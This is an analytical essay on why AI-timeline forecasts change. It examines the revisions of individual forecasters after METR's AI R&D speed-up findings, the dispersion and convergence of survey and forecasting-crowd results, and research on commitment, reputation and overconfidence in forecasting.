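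How surprising the news was depends on numbers that outsiders can't fully check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. 凤凰网 notes that a published curve supports the factor of 1.9, but there is much less public evidence for the 80% share and the 1.7. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. With 1.4 and the same 80% share, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.3, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

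The group then used several methods to date a Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's model, keeping only simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that Anthropic's employees report | Mid-2028 |

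The first method deserves the least weight. It keeps only the simulations that reached 1.7 by November, which were under 4% of Kokotajlo's August simulations. If the model was wrong for some other reason, the remaining simulations may be the ones with the most extreme settings. The authors looked for the reason and reached no strong conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

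The other three methods agree fairly well, but all of them use data from Anthropic. If the company is unusual, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several methods will be wrong at once. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the employees' reports may be too optimistic, but they also argue that their simple extrapolations may underestimate the pace of progress because they leave out any further speed-up from automation.

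In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought that some people had revised their forecasts too far, and he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought that many of the November revisions corrected earlier failures to update. He points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Opus 5.5 model had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Forecasters who made large revisions in November could have made part of that change in September. This is a fair criticism of anyone who read that estimate and ignored it, but someone who doubted Anthropic's account of itself had a good reason to wait for an outside evaluator.

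### Cotra and the FutureSearch comparison

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI by comparing AI systems with the human brain. She defined transformative AI as AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution, and her median date for it was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved the median to about 2040, citing surprisingly fast progress in some areas and a more specific, somewhat lower bar for what would count as transformative. Part of the ten-year change therefore came from the definition. In November 2023 she gave a median of thirteen years, or about 2036, for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs. This was a third milestone, so the four-year difference from her 2022 date is not a further revision of the same forecast.

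In November 2026, after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's safety policy, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as Mowshowitz quotes her. METR had been more cautious. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

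*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, charts fifteen median forecasts of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The forecasts come from Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt, the Metaculus crowd and FutureSearch itself, among others.

Most of these forecasters moved their timelines earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several moved theirs later, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier that year. Everyone who published a revision between January and April 2026 moved their timeline earlier.

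The chart is a rough but useful check on whether Kokotajlo and Lifland were unusual. FutureSearch admits that calling some of the definitions equivalent is a stretch, and it rounds the publication dates to four points in time. It also had to leave out people who never publish a second date, who may be less willing to change their forecasts. FutureSearch is not a detached observer either, because it helped write the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, where it expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

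The chart's author admitted having a fairly good idea which way the next revision would go, and took this as a reason to revise immediately. Kokotajlo and Lifland did move their forecasts earlier again in August and November, but two more revisions by two forecasters who work together are weak evidence that the whole group's revisions were predictable.

### Shared evidence or imitation

Forecasters whose timelines shift together may be reacting to the same facts or copying one another, and the records of Kokotajlo and Lifland show both. Lifland revised his forecast in 2022 because of benchmark scores, and both men revised theirs in April 2026 because of METR's measurements. But Lifland partly attributes his mid-2024 change to the people around him, and Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after talking with Greenblatt and agreeing with the general direction of his views.

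Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were about 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart in April 2025. Lifland did nearly all of the moving, which could have come from shared evidence as well as from deference to a more confident colleague. Kokotajlo already expected rapid progress in 2021, so he had little reason to revise when it came, while Lifland, whose median was 2060, had to revise a great deal. Lifland had also started by deliberately discounting early dates, because he thought people who work on AI safety are selected for believing in them. As he gave up that discount, he would have moved towards Kokotajlo even without copying him.

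Early in 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecasts in opposite directions. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 because of Lifland and Jurkovic's argument, and Lifland moved his from 2032 to 2031 because of the model that grew out of the same project. Each had a reason that others could examine, which is better than averaging their forecasts.

The reversals across the FutureSearch chart also fit shared evidence better than pure imitation. Coding agents had improved faster than expected, which gave forecasters an obvious reason to turn around in early 2026. If they had only been copying one another, it would be unclear why so many did so then. Greenblatt, for example, admitted a specific error that he couldn't have corrected by copying Kokotajlo. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he had expected AI's time horizon on software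 tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and it turned out to be around twenty times as long.

Even so, if METR's tasks are unrepresentative of real work, most of the fifteen will be wrong in the same direction. Forecasters' deference to one another makes this worse. Kokotajlo's August estimate of the doubling time already included some of Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions, so a reader who averages the three men's forecasts counts part of Greenblatt's view twice. The average will look better supported than it is, and their agreement is a poor reason to narrow the interval around it.

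## How surveys and forecasting crowds shift and converge

Surveys and forecasting websites combine the predicted dates of dozens to thousands of people into one distribution. Its range can shrink because the forecasters come to agree with each other, which can't happen with one person's forecast, yet readers often treat the distribution as if one well-informed person had written it.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

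A common way to combine forecasts is to average the probabilities that the members give to each date. The variance of the combined forecast then has two parts:

crowd's variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means.

The variance of a crowd's combined forecast is the average of the members' variances, which measures how unsure they are individually, plus the variance of their means, which measures how much they disagree. Suppose two forecasters, one centred on 2030 and the other on 2050, each have a standard deviation of 5 years, or a variance of 25. Both means are 10 years from the average of 2040, so disagreement adds 100. The total is 125, which gives a standard deviation of 11.2 years. If the two later converge on 2038 and 2042 without becoming more certain individually, disagreement adds only 4, the total is 29 and the crowd's standard deviation falls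 to 5.4 years.

If both distributions are normal, the crowd's 80% interval shrinks from 28 years to 14, while each person's own interval stays at about 13.

Some organisers average the members' percentiles instead. The average of the two forecasters' 10% dates is 2033.6 and the average of their 90% dates is 2046.4, both before and after they converge, so the crowd's interval does not reflect their disagreement. Before they converge, this 80% interval falls between their two forecasts, and each forecaster gives it only a 24% chance of containing the event. Readers therefore need to know how a crowd's range was calculated before they can interpret its width.

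The original disagreement also suggested a problem with the forecasts. If both forecasters were calibrated and their errors were independent, their means would differ by 20 years or more only about once in 200 cases. Probably at least one of them gave too narrow an interval, or they had different events in mind. They should have responded by widening their own intervals. Merely moving their estimates towards each other removes the evidence of a problem.

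### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019.

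| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance of AI that can do every task | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), a preliminary analysis, gave 2059 as the forecast date from the 2022 survey. AI Impacts' summary of the 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

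The median date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. A forecaster who believed in a constant yearly chance of human-level AI would have moved it six years later, so the fixed date suggests that researchers saw some progress they had not expected. Zhang and colleagues found more direct signs of this, since their respondents expected many individual milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016, even though the date for human-level AI stayed about the same. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so the match between 2061 and 2060 deserves little weight.

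The large shift came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when the median forecast moved 13 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period, and *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts, concludes that the researchers were as surprised by language models as everyone else.

But changing the question moves the date by much more than 13 years. AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labor", the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports a 50% date of 2116 for this in the 2023 survey, 69 years later than the date for every task. In the 2022 survey it was 2164, more than a century later than the date for every task.

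These answers are hard to reconcile. As 80,000 Hours points out, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The question asks whether the machines could be built, not whether anyone would employ them, so a preference for human priests, for example, could explain the answers only if respondents misread it. The respondents also gave AI a median 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043, and a 50% chance of being able to do every task only four years later. They do not seem to have one settled belief that all these questions measure.

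In 2022 AI Impacts said its headline date "biasedly" left out the answers about occupations. Combining the answers to both questions would have made the headline date later in every survey. It would also have made the shift from 2022 to 2023 look larger, because the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is framed. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which AI will have a given chance of reaching a milestone, and others for the chance that it will do so by a given year. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that expert surveys produce substantially different results when the framing changes. AI Impacts pools both groups, so part of the apparent disagreement among researchers may come from the difference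 in framing.

Analysts also choose how to turn survey answers into a combined forecast. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, so analysts have to fit a continuous curve to those points and then combine the curves. For the 2023 question about every task, AI Impacts took the mean of 1,714 fitted curves. The mean can differ a lot from the median. If three researchers give a 5%, a 10% and a 90% chance of AGI by some year, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%.

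It is much less clear that the researchers became more certain. In 2023 the pooled forecast gave a 10% chance of AI that could do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, a gap of 20 years. For full automation of labor, the gap was 79 years, from 2037 to 2116. In 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answers for full automation were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. These are medians of individual answers, while the 2023 figures come from a pooled curve, so the two surveys' ranges are not directly comparable.

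A closer median would by itself produce some narrowing. A 10% date can fall forty years before a median that is 45 years away, but not before one that is only 24 years away. If a researcher's range always runs from a third of the median wait to three times the median wait, it becomes half as wide when the median wait halves. The researcher now expects AI sooner, but is just as unsure in proportion to the wait.

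### Metaculus

Metaculus collects forecasts from volunteers, who can revise them whenever they like. Its question about AGI has nearly 2,000 responses, and 80,000 Hours has followed the result.

| Date of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by | 50% chance of AGI by |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | About 50 years away |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2031 |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 |

From 2020 to the end of 2024, the crowd's median forecast moved almost forty years earlier. The median and the 25% date then both moved later by two years, so the gap between them stayed at four years and, by this measure, the forecast did not narrow.

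The passing of time accounts for about half of the shift to later dates. If the December 2024 forecast gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within the next fourteen months, then once those months passed without AGI, the old 55% date would become the new median and the old 32.5% date would become the new 25% date. The crowd had put 25 percentage points of probability on the four years from 2027 to 2031. At that rate, the median should move about 0.8 years later and the 25% date about 1.2 years later. Disappointment with AI progress during 2025 could plausibly explain the rest, since several well-known forecasters pushed back their own dates that year. Many of them moved their dates earlier again in the spring of 2026, after the February figures.

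Metaculus's definition requires an AI to meet four conditions, one of which is general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours argues that this definition is too strict in one way and too loose in another. Robotics lags behind other parts of AI, so a system could do remote office work or help with scientific research for years before it met the robotic condition. But the definition does not require an AI to pursue long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

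Because all four conditions must hold, the forecast date is when the last one is met. If forecasters expect robotics to be the bottleneck, excellent news about language models may not move the median, and a delay in robotics can move it later even while software advances quickly. A steady or later median therefore may not reflect progress in software.

Groups using the same definition have also given very different dates. In 2022, 33 superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, gave AGI a median 25% chance by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters with more interest in AI, put the chance at about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT's release probably explains some of the difference, and Samotsvety had moved its own dates considerably earlier since 2022. Yet both groups had excellent records on other questions, and their dates for a roughly 25% chance of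 AGI were almost two decades apart.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. It also surveys the general public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its founding report, describes the panel as a way to track what these groups believe and why. LEAP can question the same people repeatedly, which most surveys of AI researchers can't do.

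Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, measured against 2025 performance.
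- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

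The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. If we treat the figures as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The unconditional median is the date at which the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That is halfway between the conditional median and upper quartile, so it falls around 2057 or 2058.

LEAP's target is easier than AI Impacts' in most respects, since it leaves out physical work and does not require AI to be cheaper than people. LEAP's experts also answered two and a half years later, after much further progress. Even so, their conditional date is three years later than the 2047 date in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and their unconditional date is about ten years later. Waiting for a majority of the panel to agree might add a little delay, but probably not that much. More likely, the dates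 differ because the two organisations asked different kinds of expert in different ways.

In LEAP's forecasts, individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each make up about half of the variation. If the experts all came to agree on their central forecasts but each stayed just as unsure, the pooled variance would halve and the standard deviation would fall by 29%. Journalists could then wrongly report that experts had become much more confident.

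The eighth wave also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by impact. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at 10.

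The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times provide some of the best evidence on how a crowd revises its forecasts, because nobody joined or left the group between the two measurements.

| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

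The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, mostly because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had, so they had more to correct. The public's forecasts barely changed and ended up further from the experts' than before.

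The averages changed little, but some individuals changed their forecasts substantially. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one, so most of these large moves cancelled out. This split suggests that participants either read the evidence from the same nine months very differently or give answers that vary a good deal from one sitting to the next.

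The experts did converge on one category, with the share who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome growing from 38% to 53%. But in the spring survey they gave that outcome an average probability of only 35%, so experts who agreed it was the most likely could still think it probably wouldn't happen.

### Changes in who answers

Suppose 100 people on a website forecast when AGI will arrive, each with a standard deviation of 8 years. Half the forecasts centre on 2035 and half on 2055, so the crowd's combined forecast has a mean of 2045 and a standard deviation of 12.8 years. If 40 of the people who expect AGI later lose interest and stop answering, the mean moves to 2038 and the standard deviation falls to 10.9 years. The crowd appears to have moved its forecast earlier and become more certain, though nobody has changed their mind.

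People on Metaculus choose which questions to answer, so a median could easily shift because the group of forecasters has changed. 80,000 Hours thinks the site's AGI forecasters are unusually interested in AI. If exciting news attracts more people like them, the newcomers could move the median earlier, in addition to the effect of the news itself.

AI Impacts invites people systematically, which is better, but its 2023 survey expanded from two publication venues to six, so some of the 13-year change could reflect the views of a different population. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely that the results depend on who replied. Their check can't remove the selection that happens earlier, when people who are optimistic about AI's potential decide to become AI researchers.

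Surveying the same people again is the best remedy, and LEAP's matched comparison shows that people do change their minds. Zhang and colleagues also recontacted people from the 2016 survey, and believed they were the first to do so for forecasts of AI progress. But even a fixed panel shrinks over time, and the people who stay may be those most interested in AI.

### The effect of seeing the crowd's forecast

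The two forecasters who began at 2030 and 2050 could have reached 2038 and 2042 without learning anything new about AI, by looking up their average, 2040, and each moving 80% of the way towards it. On a website that displays the crowd's forecast, people can do this every time they log in, and some may also worry about how an outlying date will look.

It is often sensible for forecasters to move their dates towards that of a well-informed person who has independent reasons for a different one. But the crowd then has less independent information than its size suggests, as with the overlapping forecasts of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt.

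Suppose 100 forecasters each have a typical error of 10 years. If their errors are independent, the error of their average is typically one year. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error of the average is about 7.1 years, because the errors they share do not cancel. Adding another thousand forecasters with the same correlation would barely reduce it. The correlation can rise when forecasters copy each other or read the same benchmark results. In either case, their dates will cluster more tightly, so the crowd will look more trustworthy even though each extra member improves the average less.

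AI Impacts' method has the advantage that researchers answer the survey privately, so they can't adjust their answers to a running total. They may still have read the previous year's results.

### Changes in what the question means

Forecasters sometimes disagree about dates because they define the event differently. Suppose one forecaster says 2030 and another says 2050 only because the second assumes that AGI must include capable robots. If the organisers rule that robots don't count, both will say 2030. The average moves ten years earlier and the disagreement disappears, but the forecasters have learned only which event the question was about. The clarification is useful and the new average is better than the old one, but the two aren't comparable.

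The Forecasting Research Institute's article on the eighth wave describes AGI in two ways. The main text gives the 90th-percentile definition, while a footnote describes the target as exceeding top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in a field is much harder than beating nine professionals in ten, so a forecaster who had the footnote in mind should give a later date.

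LEAP also had to correct how it described an earlier result. It had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most closely matched a "rapid" scenario of AI progress, and the average answer was 23%. The report first presented this as a 23% probability of the scenario. Readers objected, and a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the organisers restored the original wording. The expected share of the panel can differ from the scenario's probability. An expert who is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, but so would one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Only the second expert thinks a majority might choose it.

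## Commitment, reputation and the demand for precise dates

Forecasters who publish a date have a reason to stick to it, because readers remember it and changing it means admitting that it was wrong. Forecasters may also name a single year because journalists and audiences want one. These pressures can change what forecasters publish and sometimes what they believe, even though neither is evidence about when a technology will arrive.

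### Stating an estimate makes it harder to change

Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, tested whether people revise less after stating a first estimate. They showed 54 people, mostly students in Bonn, a bowl of 3,000 peas and paid up to 10 euros for an accurate final estimate of the number. Twenty-eight first wrote down an estimate, which an experimenter came round to record. The other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long without giving an estimate. Before making their final estimates, all 54 learned that an earlier group's average estimate was 2,615, and that such averages are often close to the truth.

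The hint of 2,615 was useful, since only 5 of the 28 first estimates were closer to the truth. Among people who had not stated an estimate, 54% gave a final answer within 300 of the hint, compared with 28% of those who had. People who had stated one were also about 500 peas further from the truth on average, so they earned less.

The sample is small, and the difference in distance from the hint narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance on one of two tests. People who had to write down an estimate gave less accurate final answers, which counts against the explanation that they had tried harder and so reasonably trusted their own estimates more. Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, again found that writing down an initial estimate makes final beliefs less accurate, and they attribute this to an internal desire to act consistently. If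 they are right, a forecaster could be reluctant to revise a date even if nobody else had noticed it.

Even a careless statement can have this effect. In another of the 2011 experiments, half of 64 participants said in a survey how much of a hypothetical 15 euros they would give to charity. Their average answer was 4.27 euros. When they later received 15 real euros, they gave 5.38 on average, and nearly two thirds gave exactly the amount they had stated. People who had not answered the question gave 7.63 on average. A forecaster who names a year offhand in an interview might stick to it in the same way, although a forecast, unlike a donation, has a correct answer that the forecaster can learn more about.

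### What observers can infer from a steady forecast

Falk and Zimmermann also examined how other people judge consistency. Participants estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in two texts, knowing that the number was the same in both. In one version of the experiment, another participant then chose one of two candidates for a third estimation task, having seen only how far apart each candidate's two estimates were. The chosen candidate received 10 euros. The other version did not include this selection step.

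Three quarters of the choosers picked the more consistent candidate. The candidates seem to have expected this, because their two estimates differed by only 17 on average, compared with 54 when nobody was choosing. Without choosers, people whose estimates were closer together also tended to be more accurate, so the choosers' preference was reasonable. But when consistency was rewarded, it was no longer significantly related to accuracy. Falk and Zimmermann (2017) likewise conclude in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* that people act consistently because others value it as a sign of skill.

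Someone who has kept the same AGI date for decades may have understood the technology unusually well from the start. But if readers admire constancy, a forecaster with no special insight can also keep a date for decades, and readers can't tell the two apart until AGI arrives.

In the 2011 paper's model, a person whose new evidence contradicts their first public answer may still repeat it if

αβ ≥ 1 − 2*l*.

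Here α is the share of people known to be competent at the task, *l* is the probability the person now gives their first answer, and β is how much they care about looking competent compared with being right. Suppose half of all forecasters are competent and β is 1, meaning that being exposed as incompetent would be as bad as giving a wrong answer. A forecaster would then repeat the old answer as long as they gave it at least a 25% chance of being right.

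This pressure weakens when everyone can see that circumstances have changed. Falk and Zimmermann suggest that this is why politicians work so hard to explain their changes of mind. AI forecasters can explain theirs more easily, because companies release new models every few months and a forecaster can cite one as the reason for a new date.

### Bold at first and stubborn later

Forecasters who want to look competent do not always resist revising their forecasts. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who makes a series of investment decisions and wants to appear to be a fast learner. The manager exaggerates new information at first, but later becomes too conservative and won't change the investments even when new information justifies it.

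An invented example shows why. Two forecasters start with the same estimate of an arrival date, which has a standard deviation of 10 years, and each receives two independent pieces of evidence. The typical error is 5 years for the expert's evidence and 17 for the novice's. If both update correctly, their typical revisions are as follows.

| Forecaster | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|
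| Expert | 8.9 years | 3.0 years |
| Novice | 5.1 years | 3.9 years |

The expert makes a larger first revision than the novice because good evidence deserves more weight. The expert's second revision is smaller because the first left less to correct. A novice who wants to pass for an expert should therefore exaggerate the first revision and understate the second.

Changing one's mind can also improve a reputation. In *Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols*, Li (2005) considers experts whose information gets better over time. If able experts' information improves faster, they will be more willing to abandon an early report, while mediocre experts will tend to repeat theirs, so consistent reports can be a sign of low ability. Repeating a report is a gamble for mediocre experts, because being right both times brings the largest reward and being wrong both times brings the smallest.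 AGI forecasters face a similar gamble. If AGI arrives in 2029, someone who has said 2029 for thirty years will probably get far more credit than someone who settled on it in 2027, so a forecaster who has begun to doubt a long-held date may still have reason to keep it.

Li's model also suggests that a survey organiser who asks for forecasts only once, at the end, gets each expert's honest latest opinion but loses the earlier one. Asking twice gives the organiser more information about the experts' ability but tempts them to distort the second answer. Asking for both opinions at the end does not help, because experts would give their latest view twice.

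In *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) tested theories of this kind on forecasts of the three-month US Treasury bill rate. If professionals distort their forecasts to look skilled, their biases should resemble the habits of the most accurate forecasters. Instead, the biases resembled those of forecasters with large errors. This counts against the models they tested and suggests that ordinary mistakes matter more than strategy. But people soon learn whether an interest-rate forecast was right, while AGI forecasters can go decades without an outcome, so the reputations of AGI forecasters depend much more on how their forecasts look in the meantime.

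### Herding and standing apart

Concern for reputation can also push a forecaster towards the consensus. If able forecasters tend to receive similar evidence, agreeing with others makes a forecaster look able, even when their own evidence suggests a different date. But Ottaviani and Sørensen, in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, show that a contest with a single winner makes forecasts differ too much, because a contestant gains more from a correct date that few others have chosen. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, bring both incentives into one framework, so a theory of strategic forecasting can explain either clustering or excessive disagreement.

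Clustering doesn't prove that forecasters are herding, either. Suppose everyone starts from a shared estimate of 2040 and gives equal weight to that estimate and to their own evidence. Two forecasters whose evidence points to 2030 and 2050 should then predict 2035 and 2045. Their forecasts are half as far apart as their evidence, although both are honest and neither has copied anyone.

*Biased surveys*, a presentation on the Bank of Spain's website, estimates that professional forecasters' honest beliefs are 30–100% less dispersed than their published forecasts and 20–30% slower to change. These estimates suggest that the forecasters exaggerated their differences to stand out rather than blend in. The result depends on the model used to infer their beliefs from what they publish, and the 100% figure would mean that they did not disagree at all. Still, it is a reason not to assume that strategic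 forecasters always make a crowd's range too narrow.

### How much precision audiences want

In 1995 Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster argued in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* that people accept some inaccuracy in exchange for a more informative estimate. In one of their examples, most people preferred an estimate of $18–20 billion for US federal spending on education in 1987 to one of $20–40 billion, although the actual figure was $22.5 billion and only the wider range contains it.

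If both were 80% intervals, the wider one would have the better interval score, 20 against 27 (lower is better). Yaniv and Foster's model of people's preferences instead divides the distance between the truth and the middle of the range by the range's width, then adds a penalty proportional to the logarithm of the width. With a weight of one on that penalty, the narrow range does better, scoring about 2.4 against 3.4.

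A forecaster who wanted to please an audience with exactly these preferences would do best to give a range as wide as their average error. If the forecast is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 years, that range would be 8 years wide and would contain the true date only 31% of the time. An 80% interval would be 26 years wide. A forecaster who kept adjusting to such an audience would therefore become badly overprecise without learning anything.

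In their 2018 paper *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons found that audiences tolerate uncertainty better than this suggests. In eleven studies, people received advice about uncertain events and then either rated it or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not penalise advisers for giving ranges or numerical probabilities. When choosing between advisers, they more often preferred the one who gave uncertain rather than certain advice.

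These findings are compatible if people dislike hesitation and very vague answers but don't mind clearly stated uncertainty. A forecaster can confidently say that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. An honest interval 43 years wide, like Eli Lifland's for an Automated Coder, is harder to present because readers may see it as no answer at all. Publishing the median and the chance of arrival by a few fixed dates seems better than narrowing the interval.

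### "Right but early"

When a predicted date passes without the event, a forecaster can defend the forecast instead of revising it. Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the growth of emerging markets, and reported the results in a 2005 book. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two classic defences experts use, that the event almost happened and that it will happen eventually, so the forecast was wrong only about timing. Tetlock's book also records experts who blamed an unforeseeable shock, said that the conditions of their forecast had never been met, or argued that they had made the right mistake because erring in the other direction would have been worse.

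Experts with a strong need for closure, meaning a dislike of leaving questions unsettled, were especially likely to resist admitting mistakes and to exaggerate how well they had done on long-range forecasts in their own field. This is worrying for AI timelines, which are mostly long-range forecasts by people who work on AI or study it closely.

The defence that a forecaster was "right but early" is sometimes true. A computer did beat the world chess champion, thirty years after Herbert Simon's deadline, and someone who had said it would never happen was more wrong than Simon. But being early means getting the date wrong, and a dated forecast is supposed to get the date right. If one person gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2030, another gives it 10%, and it arrives in 2040, the second person made the much better forecast for 2030.

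The defence is also very hard to refute, because "eventually" has no deadline. A forecaster who uses it should therefore give a new date with a probability. Someone who sincerely accepts that they were early has learned that their method produces early dates, so they should move their other forecasts later. If they leave those unchanged, they have probably not learned much.

### Professionals who revise too much

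Many economic forecasters revise their forecasts too much, whereas they would revise too little if attachment to old forecasts were the main problem. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey that began in 1968. Individuals tended to revise their inflation forecasts too far, but the average forecast moved too little. Broer and Kohlhas found the same pattern for other economic variables and in the euro area.

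The two results are compatible. Suppose new evidence shows that a technology will arrive ten years earlier than everyone thought, but each forecaster reads this evidence with some random error. Allowing for that error, each should move only halfway, so the average forecast moves by five years. If they trust their own readings too much and move 70% of the way, the average moves by seven years. Each forecaster has then overreacted, but the average has still moved less than the full ten years, which their combined evidence would justify because the random errors cancel out.

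Overconfidence can also make forecasters stick to old forecasts. *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) uses the latest official figures, which the survey's organisers send to every participant, to separate forecasters' responses to this public news from their responses to other information. For all 14 variables studied, forecasters stayed too close to their previous forecasts. For most of them, forecasters also reacted too little to the public figures and too much to other information.

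Adam and colleagues attribute all this to a single error: forecasters underestimate the noise in their private information by a factor of two to five. Forecasters who overrate their private information will overreact when more of it arrives. They will also overrate their old forecasts, which rest on earlier private information, and so give too little weight to public news. If forecasters relied on private information alone and its errors were twice as large as they thought, their 80% intervals would contain the truth only 48% of the time. If the errors were five times as large as they thought, the figure would be 20%.

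A forecaster who sticks to an old date may be overconfident rather than afraid of looking inconsistent. The survey publishes individual answers without names, so public embarrassment is a poor explanation for the anchoring in its data. Forecasters may still privately want to be consistent, and the survey data cannot rule this out because all the regular participants have stated earlier forecasts. The pea experiment is better for separating overconfidence from commitment, because only one group had stated an estimate before seeing the hint. Both effects are probably real, but the economic data give little reason to treat commitment as the main one.

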